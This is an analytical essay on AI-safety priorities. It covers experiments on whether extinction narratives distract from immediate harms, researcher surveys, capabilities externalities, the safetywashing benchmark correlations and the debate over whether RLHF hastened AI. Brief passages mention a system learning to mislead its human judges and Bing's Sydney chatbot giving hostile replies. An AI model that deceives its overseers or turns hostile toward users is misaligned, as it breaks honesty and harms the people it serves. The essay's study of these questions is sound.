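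Experiments can partly test whether talk of existential risk distracts people from AI's immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

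The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating. Hoes and Gilardi ran their third experiment in June 2024, partly to check the results of the first two.

| What people rated | Scale | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
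| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they happen | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which is what the distraction argument predicts. That fall narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment. A rough calculation from the published figures puts the true effect in that experiment between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, so a drop as big as the earlier one is unlikely.

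Safety advocates welcomed the result, and *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments tested what members of the public believed just after reading a few headlines. A foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction risk and bias, even if survey respondents rate both highly. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes made the narrower claim that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present problems.

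*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can hide social and environmental harms that researchers have already documented.

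Evidence is mixed on whether institutions favor extreme risks over present-day harms. Three of the four round-table discussions of risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 were about extreme dangers, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report left out bias and privacy. But the US executive order on AI of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, even though warnings about extinction had been widely reported that spring. The Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $200,000 in 2020. Ten American philanthropies then promised more than $200 million for work on present-day harms.

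These examples show that funding for work on present-day harms continued. They don't show whether there would have been more of it without the warnings about existential risk, and one summit's agenda is weak evidence of what governments did elsewhere. Buolamwini's claim about money and legislators remains untested, but the evidence so far counts against the simpler claim that the public can't worry about both kinds of risk.

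### What AI researchers worry about

If talk of extinction had taken over the field, it should have affected AI researchers most. Ananya Karanam of University College London and her colleagues asked more than 4,000 of them, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The researchers answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers by hand.

| Subject | Share of researchers (%) |
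|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6 |
| Misuse | 9.9 |
| Misinformation | 8.8 |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1 |
| Bias | 4.5 |
| Privacy | 4.0 |
| Alignment and control | 4.0 |
| Existential risk | 3.4 |
| Advanced AI | 2.0 |
| Training data | 1.1 |

Karanam regards the result as a corrective to media hype about extinction. It shows that few researchers put extinction first, but the same is true of the harms that dataset work addresses. Bias, privacy and training data add up to 9.6%, and existential risk, alignment and advanced AI to 9.4%. The two groups are about the same size, and the 0.2-point difference isn't meaningful because both totals may count some answers twice and one person did most of the sorting. The survey also ran only once, so it can't show whether anyone's worries had changed.

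The answers also don't contradict the ranking by expected lives. Hoes and Gilardi cite an earlier survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% probability that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction. Someone can hold that view and still worry most about misinformation, which they see every day. But 5% of eight billion people is 400 million expected lives. A small probability of extinction can therefore dominate the calculation even if hardly anyone names it as their chief worry, which is why critics of the ranking tend to attack the calculation itself.

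### How timelines change the ranking

As of late 2026, forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work still range from a few years to several decades. Even if it happens soon, the case for dropping all other work is less one-sided than people who expect this often conclude.

Short timelines favour work that takes effect quickly, whichever harm it addresses. Suppose that the foundation's label project would help 200 patients a year for ten years. If far more advanced AI replaces the medical product after three years, the project will have helped only 600 patients, worth 30 lives instead of 100. If the extinction project's research needs five years to influence how anyone builds AI, it is worth nothing if the dangerous system arrives after three years, and the full 800 expected lives if it arrives after ten.

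Short timelines especially weaken Critch's argument that work on fairness can help with existential safety. He wrote in 2020 about demands that would arise over 10 to 30 years, between 2030 and 2050. For someone who expects a dangerous system in 2028, new research on fairness would come too late to build support for other rules. Regulations already in force would matter more, because legislators could extend them in months. If dangerous systems were several decades away, Casper's lessons from present-day harms would have time to spread, and a generation of regulators could learn to audit AI on cases like the health-care algorithm.

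Neglectedness has also changed. Governments and large AI companies now discuss catastrophic risk publicly, so the scores Critch gave in 2020 are out of date, and one more person working on extinction risk may add less than they would have then. The danger may also look larger or closer than it did, which would make their work more valuable. Someone choosing between the two projects today would have to estimate both changes to know whether the ranking still holds.

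## Whether safety work on data makes AI more capable

Some safety researchers worry that fixing today's AI systems brings a catastrophe closer, because a fixed system is more useful and its maker can spend the extra income on building more powerful ones. This objection goes further than ranking data projects below research on extinction, since a low-priority project can still be harmless. The worry applies to any safety work that companies can sell, but some kinds of data work affect capabilities far more than others.

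### From a better chatbot to a dangerous model

Suppose a company sells banks a chatbot that sometimes insults their customers, so few banks buy it. The company removes abusive text from the training data and adds examples of polite answers. More banks then buy the chatbot, investors put money into the company, and it spends the money on chips and engineers for a larger model. Rivals do the same to keep up. Some years later, one of these models can help a stranger make a weapon. That model arrives earlier than it would have if the company had not fixed its chatbot, so people have less time to prepare for it.

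Each link in this story needs its own evidence.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data work improves the model | Models trained on better-filtered text score higher on tests | Observed for some data work |
| A better product brings money and staff | ChatGPT's success | Observed for the product, disputed for the safety method behind it |
| More money makes models more capable | Models trained with more computing have more general ability | Observed |
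| More capable models have more dangerous knowledge | Scores on tests of hazardous knowledge rise with general ability | Observed for knowledge, not for its use |
| Nobody else would have made the improvement soon | Guesses by people in the field | Assumed |
| Earlier arrival makes a catastrophe more likely | Arguments about time to prepare | Assumed |

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) provides much of the evidence on computing and dangerous knowledge. The models it tested before any fine-tuning ranked in almost the same order by the computing used to train them as by general ability.

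Later models fit the pattern. WMDP tests weapons-related knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues used its biology questions. On its chemistry questions, GPT-4 got 59.7% right, according to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). In November 2026, the *Beam Model Technical Report* gave scores of 78.2% for GLM-5.3 and 62.4% for its own model, Beam. It described Beam's score as limited, although GPT-4's was lower. The questions are multiple-choice, so a high score doesn't show that a model would guide someone through a real synthesis.

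### Capabilities externalities

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika (2022) proposed a way to separate safety work that speeds AI up from safety work that doesn't. They use "capabilities externality" for a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of improving safety. General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making.

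Suppose a chatbot scores 50 on a safety test and 60 on a test of general ability. Ana's team raises the safety score to 60 without changing the ability score. Ben's team also raises safety to 60, but its method raises ability to 75. Both teams can report the same safety gain, but Ben's system is also more capable. It may avoid some accidents as a result, but it may also be easier to misuse. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that greater intelligence can help or harm safety, so the overall effect of Ben's work is unclear.

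Ordinary progress might also have made Ben's chatbot just as safe. The comparison comes down to a subtraction:

extra safety = S − S₀(C)

S is the new model's safety score, C is its general ability, and S₀(C) is the safety score that ordinary models of that ability get. If ordinary models with an ability of 75 already score 60 on safety, Ben's method has added nothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika give a real example from anomaly detection, which means detecting inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tended to be better at this, but some methods improved anomaly detection with little change in accuracy.

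Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to report scores for both safety and general ability and, if they are cautious, to choose methods that barely affect general ability. This rules out some popular goals. Teaching a model what users prefer tends to make it more capable, because users prefer smarter models. Making it more truthful can mean making it more accurate, which any developer wants. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest working on honesty and on calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

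They also answer the objection that researchers must advance capabilities to study future dangers. They argue that many neglected problems need no such advance, and that other people will advance capabilities regardless. They doubt that a well-meaning company could keep a lead over the whole field, and think it would do better to put the resources into safety.

Their answer is weaker on false security, the worry that safety work will persuade companies to release models earlier. They say that many companies now lack credible safety efforts and that the field should be on guard in future. This worry applies to data work because a cleaner dataset can make a company confident enough to release a model even if the model's scores on tests of general ability stay the same. The bank chatbot could sell better, and the proposed measure would still show a safety improvement with no side effect.

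### The checklist in a paper on human feedback

Hendrycks and Mazeika turned their proposal into the X-Risk Sheet, a form with 15 questions that researchers answer about their own papers. Eight questions are about how the work might reduce existential risk, six are about the balance between safety and capabilities, and one is for noting doubts.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) filled it in for their study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), *The Expertise Problem*. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a system's outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they would prefer, and the system trains to score highly with that second model. The paper studies what happens when the judges know different things. On a simulated walking task with four simulated judges, a system that always asked the best-qualified judge earned an average reward of 890, against 259 for one that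 chose judges at random. The table condenses their answers to the six questions about balance.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does this improve safety more than general capabilities? | It should help most with goals that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, though this is uncertain |
| How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risk? | Similar methods have already improved language models, and they may let less expert people train systems for antisocial ends |
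| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Not directly, since the experiments used small simulations |
| Does it help with general goals such as prediction, efficiency or helpfulness? | It may help with helpfulness and sequential decisions |
| Does general cognitive ability strongly predict the skill? | No |
| Does it advance safety through other capabilities? | It may contribute to other gains |

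These are frank answers for a published paper. Daniels-Koch and Freedman add that they expect better human feedback to reduce existential risk on balance but aren't sure, and they refer readers to Hendrycks and Mazeika for the opposing view. The form made the disagreement public but couldn't settle it. Nobody outside the team checked the answers, a weakness the form shares with datasheets.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also completed a sheet for their own dataset project. The project labeled actions in 25 text adventure games as morally good or bad, so that researchers could test whether a game-playing system behaves decently. The labels did not make any model more capable, but to finish their experiments in reasonable time, the team had modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster. They listed this as a contribution to capabilities and judged it minor because other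 tools gave similar speedups.

### Which safety tests track general ability

A company can also present ordinary progress as safety progress by choosing a safety test that any stronger model would do well on. Ren and colleagues call this "safetywashing" and tried to find out which tests allow it.

They first gave each model a single score for general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and put them in a grid B with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate because its scores were more spread out. A standard method called principal component analysis then found the list of weights, PC₁, that separated the models most widely. Each model's score is its weighted total:

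capabilities scoreᵢ = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation across the 12 tests. Mixtral 8x22B, one of the strongest models in the group, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by this score and by each safety test, and measured how far the two rankings agreed. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

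where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 100% and reversed rankings give −100%. If four chatbots rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on ability and 2, 1, 3, 4 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the result is 80%.

For comparison, scores on tests of general ability correlated with one another at an average of 67.5%. Ren and colleagues counted anything under 40% as low. In the table, a higher score always means a safer model.

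| What the test measures | Test | Correlation with general ability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people like the answers | MT-Bench | 78.7 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2 |
| Bias, when the question lacks the facts to answer it | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3 |
| Bias, when the question supplies the facts | BBQ Disambiguated | 76.8 |
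| Stereotypes about nine social categories | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5 |
| Unequal decisions on loans, scholarships and transplants | Discrim-Eval | 33.2 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4 |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back | Sycophancy | −66.8 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP-Bio | −87.5 |

Around half of the safety tests mostly measured general ability, but three commonly used bias tests did not. The more capable models were not reliably less biased. This gives little support to an argument Ren and colleagues mention, that bias will disappear as models grow because a smarter model understands racism better and a user can simply tell it not to be racist. More capable models did score better on BBQ Disambiguated, but only because a model that reads carefully will find the stated facts. Ren and colleagues criticise Google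 DeepMind for reporting that test as a measure of safety, although the test's creators had included it only for comparison.

The finding favors people who work on present-day harms. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to choose problems that larger models won't solve by themselves, and bias fits that description better than some work that safety researchers call alignment. A researcher could therefore rank bias low because it threatens fewer lives and still accept that work on it is unlikely to be capabilities research labeled as safety work.

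The study does not show, however, that reducing bias leaves capabilities unchanged. It compared different models at one moment, so it measured whether stronger models score better on a bias test, not whether fixing a biased model also makes it stronger. With only 26 models, chance is an unlikely explanation only for correlations above about 39%, so the three bias results are compatible with no relationship. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues want developers to remeasure these correlations as training methods change.

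### The dispute over human feedback

Human feedback is the best-known case of a safety method that became part of a successful product. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to the start of 2021 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a post he published soon after ChatGPT's release.

He argued that researchers had to build the simple version of alignment before they could study how it fails. Most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they were not interested in its deeper problems, such as a system learning to mislead its judges. Several more ambitious proposals rely on the same components.

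Christiano gave two main replies to the charge that the work had hastened dangerous AI. First, he argued that safety researchers are a small share of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution should be small. Second, the more important human feedback became, the more certain it was that someone else would have developed it. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

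He also questioned whether delay would help. If companies leave their models hard to use, people will underestimate what the models can do, and investment will jump when they find out. Christiano thinks most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so he prefers gradual progress to a late rush.

A reader named Oliver disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano answered that OpenAI had improved its underlying models a good deal in between, and that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because ordinary people could talk to it directly. He thought OpenAI could have got a similar result by training on examples of good conversations.

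Their views moved closer once they compared numbers. Oliver put total investment in AI in 2023 at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that as possible and estimated that cancelling ChatGPT's release would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. Oliver estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would fund more dangerous research than the average dollar spent on AI.

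These estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole. Oliver credited human feedback with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which would make it responsible for between half a week and two weeks on Christiano's figures, and four to eight weeks on Oliver's own. All the numbers are guesses by people with an interest in the answer.

Some evidence came soon afterwards, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Oliver took it as a sign that companies couldn't sell a chatbot trained without human feedback, but he was relying on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained Sydney. If the guess was right, human feedback mattered commercially because it stopped a capable model from embarrassing its owner, as the data team's work did for the bank chatbot.

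### What each kind of data work adds

Human feedback improved a whole class of products at once. Most data work has a narrower effect, with one large exception.

| Data work | General ability | Other ways it could speed AI up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering web text for quality | Rises | Other developers copy the filter |
| Balancing or relabelling one product's data | Unchanged | That product sells better |
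| Writing a datasheet | Unchanged | A detailed recipe helps rivals |
| Removing abusive text | Unchanged or slightly lower | Cautious customers start to buy |
| Removing hazardous text | Nearly unchanged, apart from one subject | The developer releases the model sooner |

The exception is quality filtering. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at Hugging Face made a dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. The team tested each decision by training small models, more than 70 in all, that differed only in their data.

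They then asked a language model to rate 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a fast classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept the pages that scored at least 3. The resulting dataset, FineWeb-Edu, had 1.3 trillion tokens, or about a twelfth of the original. Models with 1.7 billion weights, each trained on 350 billion tokens, gave these results:

| Test | FineWeb (%) | FineWeb-Edu (%) |
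|---|---|---|
| Exam questions on 57 subjects | 33 | 37 |
| School science questions | 46 | 57 |

The filter also reduced the computing needed for training. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu got 33.6% of the exam questions right after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on this test, needed about 300 billion to match it. This is a capability gain, and on the checklist it would count as progress on the usual subject of capabilities research. The main caveat is that the models were small and the team ran only academic tests on them.

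Other groups are competing on the same problem. Researchers from universities, Apple and the Toyota Research Institute collaborated on *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), whose subtitle describes a search for "the next generation of training sets". In 2025 several of FineWeb's makers published FineWeb2, which adapts the processing to every language, according to the reference list of *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025). A project like FineWeb2 could both reduce a present-day harm to speakers of languages that developers have neglected and raise capabilities.

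Quality filtering doesn't reliably reduce harm. Penedo and colleagues found that models trained on the unfiltered FineWeb were better at predicting tweets in African American English than those trained on FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter favoured academic and encyclopedic writing, so it improved test scores but caused some of the same harm as C4's word list. Calling this filter safety work because it removes "bad" text would be the kind of claim that Ren and colleagues warn about.

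Correcting one product's data does much less to make AI more capable in general. A better label for the health-care algorithm would not help anyone build a chatbot. More varied photographs may improve face recognition, and with it police surveillance, but that is a present-day danger rather than a step towards more general AI.

A datasheet adds even less to a model's capability. If a council discloses that its repair-call data leaves out people who speak other languages, that doesn't improve anyone's model. The section on data cleaning can help other developers, because filtering methods are often trade secrets. Penedo and colleagues published their code partly to narrow the gap between companies and everyone else, so their documentation does improve other people's models. The summaries that California and the European Union require are too vague to do this. A law that required developers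 to disclose their full data-processing methods would help both auditors and competitors.

Removing hazardous text lowers a capability on purpose, and the general scores in *Deep Ignorance* barely moved. *The WMDP Benchmark* includes a completed X-Risk Sheet for unlearning, a related method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model instead of filtering its training data. In response to the balance question, the sheet states that unlearning removes specific capabilities and improves none. The paper's experiments mostly support this. In a model with 34 billion weights, the score on hazardous biology fell from 76.3% to 30.9%, and the score on general exam questions fell from 72.9% to 69.0%. The score on ordinary computer-security questions also fell, from 84% to 46%, so defenders would lose useful help.

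One question on the sheet is how the work might hasten a catastrophe. The team answered that the test questions could serve as a roadmap for someone with bad intentions, so they had screened the questions for sensitive information. That risk comes from publishing the dataset, and a score for general ability would not measure it.

### Would the gains have come anyway?

Christiano's argument that someone else would soon have made the same advance applies well to quality filtering. Penedo and colleagues say that the makers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had used educational classifiers on private data. Publishing FineWeb-Edu therefore gave smaller developers a technique that some of the largest ones already had, and probably did little to speed up the companies most likely to build a dangerous system first.

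Oliver objected to this kind of reasoning. He recalled that people who defended human feedback had told him their work mattered because nobody else was likely to do it. If that was true, they couldn't also excuse its side effects by saying that somebody else would have done the work. Safety researchers who use both arguments about the same work are counting only its benefits.

Work on a neglected harm can avoid this objection, because reducing the harm is separate from making AI more capable. Companies have strong commercial reasons to find better text, but weak ones to check whether using cost as a label for medical need overlooks sick patients. Correcting such a label doesn't produce a method that a developer of general AI would want. This defense is hardest to make for projects that serve both safety and commercial aims, such as making a chatbot polite, which companies want because it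 attracts customers.

### Trust, regulation and the price of holding back

Some people who accept that fixing a dataset speeds up AI would still fix it. Christiano compares holding back to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. The tactic might work, but it makes people put up with an avoidable harm to influence a different decision. Safety researchers could also lose the trust of the public and legislators, whose help they need for any rule that slows every company at once. Leaving present-day harms in place as a strategy would strengthen the critics Casper warned about.

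The effect on regulation could go either way. Oliver feared that ChatGPT would draw Microsoft and Google into a race and make rules harder to pass. Another commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden, disruptive products might make the public want regulation. Well-repaired products might also make people complacent.

A rough calculation shows how much speeding up it would take to outweigh the good that a repair does. Take the foundation's label project, which was worth 100 lives, and assume that each week by which powerful AI arrives earlier raises the probability of extinction by one in 10,000. The project breaks even if it speeds AI up by

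100 / (8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000) = 1/8,000 of a week

or about 76 seconds. If a week adds only one in a million, the figure is about two hours. If Christiano is right that a slightly earlier and more gradual arrival does no harm, there is no limit at all.

A limit of seventy-six seconds is less strict than it sounds. It is about one part in 3,400 of three days, and Christiano guessed "a few days" for several years of work on human feedback and language models at OpenAI. Correcting a label in one medical product could plausibly stay below the limit if the work uses no new method and the revenue goes to a company that doesn't build general AI. A quality filter that every developer can download might exceed it, so its makers need either a much larger benefit to set against the risk or good evidence that the leading companies already had something like it.
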